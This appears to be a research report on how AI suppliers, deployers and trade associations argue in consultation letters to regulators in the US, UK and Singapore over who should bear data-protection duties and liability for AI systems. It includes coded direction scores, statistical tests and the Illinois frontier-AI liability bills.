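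At the same event, an HHS research agency described a programme to develop an AI agent for patients with heart failure. According to HHS, the agent could diagnose patients, change their medicines and prescribe new ones without referring them to a clinician. Separate teams would build a system to help people supervise it. The hospitals say little in their letters about who should be accountable for such an agent, because they assume that a clinician approves the AI's output.

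### Banks

The Treasury asked for views on AI in finance in June 2024 and published a report that December. The letters compared here include none from banks to the Treasury, so it is unclear whether American banks want the same things from their suppliers as hospitals do.

A year before the Treasury's request, federal bank regulators issued joint guidance under which a bank stays responsible for meeting its legal obligations even when a supplier does the work. A bank that bought a model to assess loan applications could hardly expect the kind of exemption that the Health IT End-Users Alliance wanted. Banks are therefore likely to ask for test results, documentation and access for auditors more than for relief from liability.

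Letters from the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which speaks for large banks, would be a good test of this prediction. If the two groups opposed new duties for suppliers, or asked only for lighter supervision of banks, their letters would count against it. Researchers could then compare the results with what financial firms told regulators in London and Singapore.

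## Letters to regulators in the United Kingdom and Singapore

Regulators in the UK and Singapore have mostly applied existing laws to AI and published guidance on how to follow them. Brown (2023) described a British approach that relied on existing statutes and separate regulators for each sector. Singapore's newest guidelines on personal data in generative AI, issued on 20 July 2026, are advisory, but they interpret binding duties (Baker McKenzie, 2026), so a company that ignores them risks breaking the law.

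Existing laws assign duties by role, such as controller or processor. A company that wants fewer duties can argue that it belongs in a different role, without asking for a rule change. Many of the letters to British and Singaporean regulators contain this kind of argument.

### Who controls the data when a customer uses a model?

In August 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, consulted on how to divide responsibility between companies that develop generative AI and companies that deploy it. This was the last of five calls for evidence on generative AI. The series drew responses from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public, according to the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, but the fifth call drew only 16 responses.

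Besides controllers and processors, the law recognises joint controllers, organisations that decide together why and how to use personal data. In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the ICO took the provisional view that a processor may make everyday decisions, such as which hardware or security arrangements to use, but that an organisation making overarching decisions about what data to use, where to get it and what to use it for is a controller.

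One of the ICO's examples is a law firm that uses a language model to summarise legal documents. The firm decides the purpose of the processing. But if it uses a closed model, which it can access only on the developer's terms, the developer has already chosen the training data, architecture and main settings, which partly determine how the model will handle clients' data. The ICO reasoned that a customer that can't understand or change those choices doesn't fully control the processing.

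The consultation applied this to a developer that fine-tunes a closed model for a customer and runs it in its own cloud:

| Step | Developer's role | Customer's role |
|---|---|---|
| The developer collects data and trains the model | Controller | None |
| The customer sends its own data for fine-tuning | Most likely a processor | Controller |
| The developer fine-tunes the model with that data | Processor if the customer has meaningful influence over the main decisions, otherwise joint controller | Controller or joint controller |
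| The developer runs the new version for the customer | Processor or joint controller, by the same test | Controller or joint controller |
| The developer uses what people type in to train later models | Separate controller | Has to agree to share the data |

The ICO thought that customers of closed models often lack meaningful influence, so it considered the developer and customer likely to be joint controllers. A contract that calls the developer a processor wouldn't by itself determine the developer's role.

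Under this approach, a developer can reduce its responsibility by disclosing more. The ICO accepted that a developer may be a processor if it gives the customer enough information to check that the processing is lawful. A developer that keeps its training data and tests secret is more likely to share responsibility for what happens later. BSA's 2026 paper on the AI value chain gave developers no such incentive to disclose, because it took each company's lack of knowledge as given.

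Developers can also reduce their responsibility by giving up control. According to the ICO, a company that downloads an open model and changes it on its own computers will probably be a separate controller. The developer is still responsible for publishing any personal data the model contains. But developers of open models already have roughly the limited responsibility for customers' later actions that developers of closed models asked for in this consultation.

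### The industry's counterarguments

The ICO published a summary of the responses in December 2024. Generative AI developers accepted that they are controllers when they train a model, but not when a customer uses it. The prevailing argument among technology companies and trade bodies was that developers have too little influence over that later stage to be controllers, and are therefore processors. This fits the prediction for developers, since they accepted responsibility for the stage that only they carry out and wanted their customers to be responsible for the next one.

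Some respondents, including two generative AI developers, conceded that they might occasionally be joint controllers. However, they said that customers usually have entirely separate purposes, for example when they fine-tune a model, which would make the developer and the customer separate controllers. Unlike a processor, a separate controller makes its own decisions, but either label would spare the developer from sharing responsibility for the customer's use. The ICO didn't name the respondents, so the processor and separate-controller arguments may have come from different companies.

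The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024) gives a fuller version of the industry's case. The Centre is a think tank funded by a law firm and member companies. Its response is dated 2 October, two weeks after the deadline. The ICO had warned that it might not consider late replies, so this response may not be one of the 16.

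The Centre gives the example of a developer that trains a model on public data and licenses it to a company that took no part in the training. The licensee decides whether to fine-tune the model, which products to put it in and what personal data to add, often without the developer knowing. The Centre concludes that the two companies are successive controllers, never joint ones, because controller status depends on who controls the processing at each point.

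The Centre also objects to the ICO's emphasis on how much a customer knows about the model. It argues that this knowledge matters for transparency but doesn't determine who the controller is. In its view, even an unsophisticated customer can test how a model performs for its own purpose, and a customer shouldn't be able to turn the developer into a controller by neglecting basic checks.

Whether the ICO or the Centre has the better argument depends on what goes wrong. Suppose the hospital's discharge tool inserts a stranger's address that the model memorised during training. The ICO's view is more convincing in this case because, although the hospital chose to summarise its notes, only the developer chose the training data, and the hospital was unlikely to find the address by testing. If the hospital instead runs the tool on records that it has no right to use, the developer's earlier choices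 are irrelevant, and the Centre is right that the hospital alone should be responsible.

The ICO's method can handle both cases because it assigns roles separately for each activity. The Centre mainly objects to the starting assumption that closed models probably involve joint control. The objection is reasonable, since the maker of any software decides much of what the software does with data, yet the ICO accepts that a maker sometimes has no role in the customer's processing. The ICO treats closed generative models differently because customers often can't understand or change them, but that is also true, to a lesser degree, of much ordinary software.

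### Why the ICO kept its view

The ICO maintained its position, repeating that developers' earlier decisions may influence how a model operates in use, leaving customers without meaningful control over all of the processing. It also thought some respondents had misunderstood joint controllership, which doesn't make both companies equally responsible for everything. They can agree on who will do what.

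This reply addresses duties better than liability. The Centre had described joint controllers as jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could claim the whole loss from either company. An agreement about which company answers people's requests for their data doesn't remove that risk, so a developer could accept the ICO's explanation and still have a financial reason to reject the joint controller label.

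Respondents disagreed about contracts. One technology company said that joint controllership creates confusion and that contracts clearly defining roles and liabilities would work better. A trade body warned that the stronger party in a joint arrangement might unfairly push its obligations onto the other. That risk exists in any negotiated division of work, including the contracts the technology company preferred. The ICO answered that no contract overrides the facts about who controls the processing, which limits what a large supplier can gain from its standard terms.

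The law firm Cripps called the ICO's analysis "accurate, sensible and methodical" but was concerned about how developers, deployers and the many other companies in a chain would divide the work in practice. This differs from the developers' objection, because a company can accept joint controllership and still not know how to organise it.

Some respondents suggested that a developer remains a processor when it uses a customer's data to improve its own models, because the customer also benefits. The ICO firmly rejected this, replying that a developer using data for its own purposes is a controller, regardless of who else benefits. Cobbe and colleagues had expected this result in 2023.

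### What 16 unnamed responses can show

The ICO reports that five of the seven organisations that responded through its survey (71%) agreed with its initial analysis. Another nine responses came by email, and the ICO doesn't say in its summary how many of those agreed. Between five and 14 of the 16 responses, or 31% to 88%, could therefore have agreed.

The respondents included five from the technology sector, four industry groups, two law firms and one creative industry organisation. "Technology sector" could cover a model developer, a cloud provider or a medical software company, so readers can't tell from the summary whether those tiers disagreed. The summary mentions no hospital or bank. The developers' position is fairly clear, but the position of the customers who would be joint controllers with them is not.

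The replies that organisations published themselves don't fill this gap. *Generative AI call for evidence* (2024) is from the British Copyright Council, which represents writers, performers and other rights holders, who fall outside the four tiers. The trade association techUK says it answered all five calls, but its account of the main themes, *Taking full advantage of generative AI benefits* (2024), covers flexibility, transparency and open source without saying who should be the controller.

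Cloud providers are also hard to assess. Under the ICO's approach, a company that only rents out computers should easily be able to claim that it is a processor, because processors may choose hardware and security arrangements. A developer that hosts its own model has a weaker claim to that status. The summary doesn't identify any company that only rents out computing power, so it doesn't show whether such a company supported the developers or was content to let them become joint controllers.

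### Platforms that want control without liability

In 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the ICO and three other British regulators coordinate, asked for views on AI and consumers. One of its questions was who should be accountable when AI risks materialise, and the forum listed consumers, firms (including integrators and developers) and regulators as possibilities.

CCIA is a technology trade association, and many of its members develop generative AI or build it into their products. In its *Response to Call for Input*, CCIA argued that liability arising from misuse "should sit with the user misusing the service". It also argued that making intermediaries liable would lead them to shut down legitimate activity to avoid risks they can't easily predict.

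The forum had asked about AI risks in general, but CCIA's answer covers only misuse. Its concern is reasonable when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam messages, but a consumer who follows the instructions and still gets harmful financial advice hasn't misused anything. CCIA doesn't say which company should pay in that case, although the forum had invited it to choose.

Elsewhere in the letter, CCIA says that operators of digital platforms can manage some risks better than individual users can, so it wants regulators to let app store operators keep reviewing apps and removing malicious ones, which may increasingly include malicious uses of AI. Under the control principle, a company that decides which apps people can install should answer for at least some of those decisions, but CCIA does not treat the platforms' control as a reason to make them liable.

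In the letter, CCIA also says it belonged to an industry coalition that had called for the withdrawal of the EU's AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025. The coalition objected partly because the directive might disrupt contracts that divide liability between businesses. CCIA's stated reason was that these contracts let businesses tailor liability to their needs, but large suppliers also have the most to lose if a law overrides their contracts.

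British evidence from companies that use AI is still missing. The government's 2023 White Paper on AI regulation asked whether existing law would divide legal responsibility fairly over an AI system's life, and financial regulators have asked firms about models they buy from others. None of the letters compared here responds to the White Paper or to the financial regulators' questions. Replies from banks would be the most useful, because a bank has to answer to its regulator for a model it may not be able to inspect.

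### Software suppliers and an insurer on the same draft

In July 2023 Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) consulted on guidelines for AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. It received and published only seven responses, according to the PDPC's *Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024), but they include suppliers and a probable deployer commenting on the same paragraphs, which is rare.

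In Singapore's law, an "organisation" has the full set of duties, like a controller, and a "data intermediary" handles data on the organisation's behalf, like a processor. The draft gave companies that used AI primary responsibility for complying with the law and encouraged suppliers of customised AI systems to help them.

The software association BSA (2023), whose members included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Salesforce, welcomed the sentence about primary responsibility. It wanted the PDPC to define developers and deployers clearly, so that each duty would go to the company best able to identify and reduce the risk. It also proposed new wording under which suppliers would provide "sufficient information" instead of training a customer's decision-makers, and the customer would do the training. For AI that decides on its own, BSA kept training by the supplier as one option.

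Under this change, the software company in the discharge example would write a guide saying that the tool sometimes omits allergies, and the hospital would have to take doctors off the wards to teach them to check. BSA's reason was that the customer knows best how it will use the tool. That is a good reason for the hospital to take part in the training, but the supplier knows more about the errors doctors need to look for.

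BSA also objected to asking data intermediaries to map training data and record where it came from. It argued that these tasks belong to the organisation, since the law requires intermediaries only to protect data and to stop keeping it once it is no longer needed.

The other response appears to come from the insurer AIG, although only the name of the PDPC's file identifies it. AIG (2023) agreed with the draft that suppliers should find out what information their customers need and design systems that can produce it, and considered suppliers "in the best position" to do so. It also suggested a new section for cases in which the supplier is itself a controller and not just an intermediary. BSA, by contrast, wanted fewer duties for suppliers acting as intermediaries.

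The insurer AIG wrote "No comments" beside the sentence that gave its own tier primary responsibility. It may have agreed with the sentence, or seen no chance of changing it. It did comment on its other duties, asking for fewer limits on using personal data to improve AI and for shorter notices to customers. Those requests would reduce AIG's duties without shifting them to suppliers, so they don't affect a direction score.

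The PDPC tightened its wording on suppliers but defended data mapping and recording, saying these practices help identify and manage data breaches. According to the National Law Review, the final guidelines kept primary responsibility with the organisation using the AI. One respondent wanted a general rule making any organisation that uses personal data in an AI system fully responsible for the system's decisions. The PDPC replied that liability beyond data protection was outside the law's scope, so the docket contains little about who should be liable for other kinds of harm.

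Researchers can compare the letters to the PDPC with its official summary. The PDPC reported BSA's objection about data intermediaries accurately, but it covered all detailed wording changes with a remark that some respondents had proposed textual edits. A researcher who read only the summary would not learn that BSA wanted to give customers the job of training their staff. In April 2024, after complaints that the summary hadn't reflected some responses, the PDPC issued its *Addendum to Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024). It added material on matters such as synthetic data and cybersecurity but still left out BSA's edit. The ICO's summary could have similar gaps, but researchers can't check without the letters.

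### From two roles to three

In January 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed a voluntary governance framework for generative AI. BSA (2024) agreed that model developers were well placed to lead work on a "shared responsibility" approach, a term from cloud computing. It added that this didn't mean developers should take on most of the responsibilities, since they don't know enough about how customers use their models.

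BSA gave the example of a customer that uses an AI system for a high-risk purpose when the system wasn't designed for such purposes. It wanted the customer to manage the risk, and noted that the EU AI Act took the same approach. It also said that companies integrating a model into their products should have commitments that reflect that role. It said this two years before its paper on what integrators can and can't know. BSA supported sharing information along the chain, but not requirements to disclose confidential information or to have outsiders test AI. No letters from a model developer or a deployer were available to compare with BSA's.

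Singapore's categories matched the supply chain more closely by June 2026, when the PDPC consulted on personal data in generative AI. The draft covered model providers, system providers (who build systems for others to use) and system deployers, which correspond to developers, integrators and deployers. It had no separate category for cloud providers. BSA (2026) recommended keeping the three roles and standardising how companies share information.

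The App Association signed its letter under its other name, the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT). In *Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT said the draft "rightly" gave deployers primary responsibility, but deployers could fulfil it only if model and system providers gave them enough information. It proposed a concise document covering the categories of personal data used in training, how long the provider keeps data, how often the model leaks personal data in tests, and the known risks. A deployer could refer people to that document instead of writing its own technical explanation.

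ACT's proposal is more specific than a general call for transparency. A hospital, for example, could use a measured leakage rate to compare two tools. But ACT also accepted that providers could describe training data in general terms to protect intellectual property, which would give developers some of the latitude they had sought in the EU. ACT's members buy from large developers and sell to other businesses, so they have reasons both to want more disclosure and to limit it.

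The published copy of the letter is dated 20 July, almost three weeks after the consultation closed and the same day the PDPC issued the final guidelines. The PDPC may not have considered this version, so similarities between the letter and the guidelines aren't enough to show that ACT influenced the PDPC.

Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026) reports that deployers keep primary responsibility under the final text. They must obtain enough information about the safeguards further up the supply chain before they buy a system. Among companies that process data for others, model providers should document their safeguards and make the documents available, and system providers should share details of their security, testing, performance and data breach procedures. This division resembles what American hospitals asked for, except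 that a deployer is still responsible if its supplier refuses to share the information.

ACT also commented on AI agents, which can use other companies' tools to carry out a task. It wanted responsibility to lie with the companies that have control and can reduce the risk, not to fall by default on the smallest or most visible company. ACT supported Singapore's separate governance framework for agentic AI. None of the letters compared here was written about that framework, so it isn't possible to say whether developers and deployers disagreed about it.

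### Banks and the AI they buy

From November 2025 to January 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risks in financial institutions. Under the guidelines, a bank would stay responsible for the risks of AI it buys. It would have to test the AI with its own data, do extra testing if the supplier disclosed too little, and update its contracts to include terms such as audit rights and notice when a supplier introduces AI, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

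ASIFMA (2026) replied for about 150 members, including banks, asset managers, law firms and companies that run financial markets. It said financial institutions should keep full responsibility for the models they develop themselves, but suppliers should remain accountable for whatever they control. It also wanted clearer expectations about the assurances suppliers give, such as certificates, and proposed a dialogue about how to divide responsibility.

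This fits the prediction that deployers will try to move responsibility upstream, but it takes up only a small part of a 13-page letter. ASIFMA mostly asked for lighter requirements on its own members, such as shorter records for low-risk AI and no compulsory new committee. It also wanted narrower rules on bought AI, and most of the institutions thought the guidelines should cover AI that they procure but not every service whose supplier uses AI. ASIFMA wanted notification requirements to focus on the general-purpose model providers that a bank contracts with directly, such as the one behind ChatGPT.

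A bank might not want notice from every supplier, even though it would gain information, because the Monetary Authority of Singapore supervises financial institutions and not the companies that train models. The Authority can influence those companies mainly through their contracts with banks, so whenever it expects something new of a supplier, a bank has to negotiate the term and then check that the supplier complies. American hospitals faced a different choice because they were writing to a department that could also regulate the makers of health record software.

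ASIFMA had a stronger objection to the extra testing. It asked what would count as inadequate disclosure by the supplier of a commercial model, and noted that banks can see little of such a model's training data. Testing can show a bank how a model treats the bank's loan applicants, but not what the developer trained it on. If a bank has to do more testing when a supplier refuses to disclose something, the supplier can avoid the expense of disclosure and leave its customer to pay for the tests.

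For a practical way to divide responsibility, ASIFMA pointed to an existing paper, hosted by Google, on cloud best practices for Singapore's financial institutions. Banks that use a division published by a supplier as their starting point for AI may also adopt the supplier's assumptions about what suppliers should do, though a cloud provider and its customers may well agree on how to divide security work.

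### Comparing the letters

Coding the six letters that allocate responsibility gives these results. Each coding is one reasonable reading, and BSA's two letters count as coming from an association of integrators:

| Letter | Probable tier | Away | Accepting | Shared | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA, 2023 | Integrators | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BSA, 2024 | Integrators | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
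| ACT, 2026 | Integrators | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| CCIA, 2026 | Mixed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AIG, 2023 | Deployer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ASIFMA, 2026 | Deployers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Suppliers and deployers differ in where they move responsibility, not in the sign of their scores, which are all positive. BSA and CCIA move it towards customers and users, while AIG and ASIFMA move it towards suppliers. The two scores of 1 are weak evidence because each rests on a single statement.

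ACT's score is 0.25 whether its members are integrators or deployers, but for different reasons, so the counts need to appear beside the score. If they are integrators, ACT's support for deployers' primary responsibility moves responsibility away from its members, and its two requests for upstream documentation count as shared. If they are deployers, they accept primary responsibility, and the two requests move documentation work away from them.

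All these organisations accept that suppliers should give their customers some information. Even CCIA lists "appropriate disclosures" among the requirements for responsible AI development and describes model cards as a source of information for deployers. This doesn't affect its score because it doesn't ask for a duty to publish them. The organisations disagree more about who is responsible when the information is missing or wrong. BSA and ACT support primary responsibility for deployers. AIG left the sentence about responsibility unchanged, and ASIFMA accepted full responsibility only for models that financial institutions develop themselves.

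No letter in the table comes from a foundation model developer writing for itself or from a company that only rents out computing power. Developers appear unnamed in the ICO's summary, and cloud providers appear as members of BSA alongside many other software companies. Researchers therefore can't use the British and Singaporean letters to test whether cloud providers want something different from developers. Rajah & Tann reported that the Monetary Authority was still reviewing feedback on its consultation after March 2026. If the regulator publishes the submissions, and they include some from developers or cloud providers, researchers could compare those answers with the banks' answers to the same questions.

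## Testing the prediction against exceptions and rival explanations

The table below lists every document with a direction score, from all four jurisdictions. It separates liability from the duty to supply information. A dash means the author didn't clearly assign that kind of responsibility. ACT and the App Association are the same organization. Google's score covers a single paragraph.

| Author and docket | Probable tier | Who should be liable | Who should supply information | Direction score |
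|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, White House 2025 | Developer | Customers and end users, for misuse | Developer | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, US accountability docket 2023 | Developer | Integrators for their own uses, otherwise shared | Developer | −0.5 |
| OpenAI, EU AI Act 2022 | Developer | – | – | −0.5 |
| DIGITAL SME Alliance, EU AI Act 2022 | Integrators | – | – | 1 |
| App Association, White House 2025 | Integrators | – | Developers and integrators | 0.29 |
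| BSA, Singapore 2023 | Integrators | – | Suppliers | 0.5 |
| BSA, Singapore 2024 | Integrators | – | Companies along the chain | 0.33 |
| ACT, Singapore 2026 | Integrators | – | Developers and integrators | 0.25 |
| CCIA, UK 2026 | Mixed | Users, for misuse | – | 1 |
| Federation of American Hospitals, HHS 2026 | Deployers | Developers for flaws, hospitals for care | Developer | 0.17 |
| Health IT End-Users Alliance, HHS 2026 | Deployers | Not a hospital that was careful | Developer | 1 |
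| AIG, Singapore 2023 | Deployer | – | Supplier | 1 |
| ASIFMA, Singapore 2026 | Deployers | – | Suppliers | 0.25 |

All ten documents that assign information duties give at least part of the work to suppliers, including the documents that suppliers wrote. The tiers differ more clearly on liability. Google, Anthropic and CCIA want at least some of it to fall downstream, while the two hospital groups want hospitals to bear less of it. The cost argument predicts this split, but only five documents deal with liability.

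The prediction for developers was to fail if, together, they accepted as much responsibility as they passed on. In their three documents, they accept responsibility eight times and pass it on four times, so the prediction fails by that standard. The count is crude because it gives a promise to watermark images the same weight as liability for an injury. On liability alone, the developers pass responsibility on twice and never accept it outright. In these documents, then, the prediction holds for liability but not for duties.

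Deployers fit the prediction better. They moved responsibility away from themselves in 11 statements and accepted it in three. Integrators mostly fail the stricter test, which requires them to ask in a single letter that developers answer for the model and deployers for its use. Only the App Association's framework comes close. BSA directed most of its demands at customers and the DIGITAL SME Alliance directed its demand at developers, a split that counts against the prediction. The table includes no cloud providers, so the prediction about them remains untested, although Microsoft's letter on open models is some evidence against it.

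This evidence doesn't show how common each stance is. The White House received 10,068 responses to its 2025 request, and the table includes two of them. Every document is in the table because its author wrote about responsibility. If nine in ten hospitals didn't mind who was liable and the rest wrote to blame their suppliers, a table of letters about liability would include only those that blamed suppliers, making hospitals look unanimous.

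### A test within one docket

Suppose four developers and four deployers answer the same consultation, and all the developers push responsibility downstream while all the deployers push it upstream. How likely would that split be if tier made no difference?

Four of the eight letters point downstream. If tier is irrelevant, any four of the eight companies could equally well have written them. The number of ways to choose four companies from eight is

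8! ÷ (4! × 4!) = 70

and in only one of these are all four developers. The probability is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014. Statisticians call this Fisher's exact test. It needs no assumption about how strongly companies feel, only a direction for each letter. If the researcher hadn't predicted which tier would point which way, the opposite split would have looked just as striking, and the probability would double to about 0.029.

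With so few letters, one exception on each side is enough that the result could easily be due to chance. If three developers and one deployer point downstream, 17 of the 70 possible arrangements fit the prediction at least that well, so chance alone would produce such a split 24% of the time. With ten companies in each tier, one exception on each side would matter much less, because only 101 of 184,756 arrangements would fit as well.

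The test also allows for a docket in which most letters lean the same way. If all four developers and two of the four deployers point downstream, chance would produce the developers' unanimity 21% of the time. If all eight companies point downstream, the test can't detect any effect of tier.

The letters must also be independent. If the four developers worked from one shared draft, their letters should count as one. That leaves one downstream letter and four upstream letters, which can be arranged in five ways, so the probability rises from 0.014 to 0.2. The developers' joint paper on the EU Code of Practice makes this a realistic worry.

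The closest real case is Singapore's 2023 consultation on personal data, where BSA and AIG commented on the same paragraphs and took opposing positions. The predicted result would occur by chance half the time with only one letter on each side.

### Combining several dockets

Few dockets will attract enough letters from every tier, so researchers will want to combine dockets. They can't compare direction scores across tiers, because a developer and a hospital that each blame the other both score +1. They need to measure how strongly each letter shifts blame downstream rather than upstream. For a developer, this is the direction score, and for a deployer it is the direction score with its sign reversed. For the tiers in between, coders have to check whom each statement blames.

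On this scale, developers in the table lean upstream by an average of 0.25 and deployers by an average of 0.6. The gap is in the predicted direction, but the seven documents come from six dockets, and no docket includes both a developer and a deployer. The gap could therefore reflect differences in what each government asked.

Pooling letters from different consultations can be misleading. In an invented example, nine developers and one deployer answer the first consultation, and every letter scores +0.6, leaning downstream. One developer and nine deployers answer the second, and every letter scores −0.2, leaning upstream. Across both consultations, developers average 0.52 and deployers −0.12, a gap of 0.64, even though the two groups agreed completely within each consultation.

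A regression can correct for this by giving each docket its own baseline:

downstream lean = tier effect + docket effect + company effect + remainder

The docket effect absorbs whatever all the letters in one consultation have in common, so the tier effect measures only the difference between tiers that answered the same questions. That difference is zero in the invented example.

The company effect accounts for repeated letters from the same sender. BSA's letters to Singapore in 2023, 2024 and 2026 aren't independent, because its staff didn't start afresh each time. Suppose ten companies write four letters each, and the correlation between two letters from the same company is 0.8. The 40 letters then give about as much information about the average as 12 independent letters would, since 40 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 12.

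Tran and colleagues used baselines for both organisations and dockets in their study of American comments. The share of cited research still in preprint form ranged from 26% among trade groups to 51% among civil society groups. But once they allowed for comment length and repeated comments from the same organisations, they found no reliable difference between any of the groups.

They also corrected for the number of comparisons. Comparing four tiers in pairs takes six tests, and if the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%. The odds of citing their own work were twice as high for universities as for businesses, and 2.8 times as high for government bodies, but neither difference was statistically significant after the correction.

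### Two developers and a liability bill

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, both foundation model developers, took opposite sides on a bill in Illinois that would limit developers' liability. This was legislative lobbying and not a consultation, so it doesn't belong in the table of letters, but it is the clearest exception to the idea that companies in one tier want the same thing. Three Senate bills matter:

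| Bill | Main terms | OpenAI | Anthropic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Shields frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", on conditions | Supported it in April, disowned the shield in May | Opposed | In committee |
| SB 3261 | Safety and child protection plans, incident reports, audits and civil penalties | No recorded position | Supported | Overtaken by SB 315 |
| SB 315 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and annual outside audits | Supported | Supported | Law since July 2026 |

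The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations or with computing that cost more than $100 million.

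A developer would not be liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its tests, though it could leave out trade secrets. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. OpenAI had already raised the idea of recognising outside frameworks with California's governor, in a letter by Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

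The liability shield protects only developers. Downstream organizations such as integrators and hospitals would keep whatever liability existing law gives them, so injured people would have to seek compensation from them. OpenAI's support for the bill in April was therefore close to what the cost argument predicts.

Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois bill did not fit the prediction. The bill's liability shield would have covered Anthropic too, yet the company called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anthropic may have given up little by opposing it, since experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass. Its position is also compatible with its 2023 letter, which asked lawmakers to divide liability between tiers, because a company can reject a near-total exemption and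 still want its customers to pay for part of the harm.

Two law professors criticised the bill's standard. Anat Lior told Munis that the law doesn't typically consider the state of mind of a company that engages in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

SB 3261, which Anthropic backed, would instead have added duties. According to the official summary, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), the bill would have required a public safety and child protection plan, whistleblower protection, and outside audits of large developers. Munis reports that it would also have made developers liable when a model seriously harms a child. The official summary mentions only civil penalties, so it is unclear how far the bill would have changed who compensates victims.

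In May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer telling the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 for its contribution to national safety standards and had been silent on the shield.

The text of SB 3444 makes this explanation hard to accept. A developer publishes the protocol and the report to qualify for the shield, and the bill sets no penalty for publishing neither. Without the shield, companies would have little reason to publish either. The bill's sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI", Transformer reports.

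Both companies then supported SB 315, which incorporated much of SB 3261 but dropped its child protection rules. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes months of private talks involving both companies, each with its own lobbyist. Anthropic also backed a stricter House bill, HB 4705, that kept the rules on chatbots used by children. OpenAI had more to lose from those rules because ChatGPT has a much larger public audience than Anthropic's Claude. Some of the remaining difference between the companies' positions could therefore come from their business further downstream.

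SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that the audits begin in 2028 and that the attorney general enforces the law. The law gives private individuals no right to sue except under its whistleblower rules.

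The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and BillTrack50 (2026) also lists it as in committee.

The two companies eventually agreed about duties, as developers in the table of letters often do. SB 315 didn't settle their argument about liability, and neither company has said in these statements how much of a catastrophe's cost a developer should bear.

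The tier explanation accounts for OpenAI's change of position no better than it does for the disagreement. OpenAI was a foundation model developer in both April and May, so its tier can't explain why it stopped supporting the shield. But a company's position on a bill is poor evidence of what it wants, because it has to support or oppose all the provisions together. In a comment letter, OpenAI could have asked for the safety report and rejected the shield.

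### Companies in several tiers

A company that builds products on its own model pays for harm from those products whether the law holds developers or deployers liable. In the earlier cost example, it would take both precautions and pay 40. Suppose a developer uses a quarter of its output in its own products and sells the rest to other companies. It pays 40 on its own products under either rule. On outside sales, it pays nothing if only deployers are liable and 60 if only developers are, so its average cost is 10 under the first rule and 55 under the second. It still prefers deployers to be liable, but the difference is 45, compared with 60 for a developer that sells everything to others.

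The more a company uses its own models in its own products, the less it should push liability downstream. The letters don't show this pattern so far. Google sells many products built on its own models, but its 2025 paragraph has the same liability score as Anthropic's 2023 letter. Both scores are 0.5, but each is based on only two statements, so they can't rule out a difference. To test for one, researchers would need to know what share of each developer's model use occurs in its own products, and companies seldom publish that figure.

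In 2021 Microsoft asked for responsibility to be placed close to the final use, and in 2024 it discussed licensing the computing environments that it runs itself. Microsoft is an even harder case because either position could help one part of its business and hurt another. Amazon is missing from the comparison because its views on responsibility appear only through BSA, where it is one of many members.

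One remedy is to classify relationships instead of companies. Cen and colleagues mapped the supply chain this way, and noted that user data often flows back upstream to improve models. A coder could record whether each statement in Microsoft's letter concerns companies that rent its computers, developers whose models it hosts, or customers of its office software. If Microsoft asks to be treated as infrastructure in one relationship and asks its own suppliers for more documentation in another, its tier in each relationship would explain each request, even though no single tier describes the whole company.

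Google made much the same argument for open models in 2024 as it did for all developers in 2025. This counts against the prediction that developers push responsibility downstream hardest when they publish their models' weights. If control had determined Google's position, its 2025 letter should have been milder. However, Google publishes the weights of only its smaller models, so its letters may not reflect the views of a company such as Meta, which had committed more to open models.

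SB 3444 would have offered every frontier developer the same protection but required less of those that released open weights. The safety protocol had to describe monitoring only where the developer deployed the model itself, so a developer that published the weights and left others to run the model would have had less to describe.

A company that changes tier would provide the best evidence, because its history, home country and reputation mostly stay the same. Suppose an integrator leans upstream by 0.2, then leans downstream by 0.3 after it starts training a general model that others can build on. If integrators that didn't change tier moved downstream by 0.1 over the same period, the estimated effect of changing tier is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

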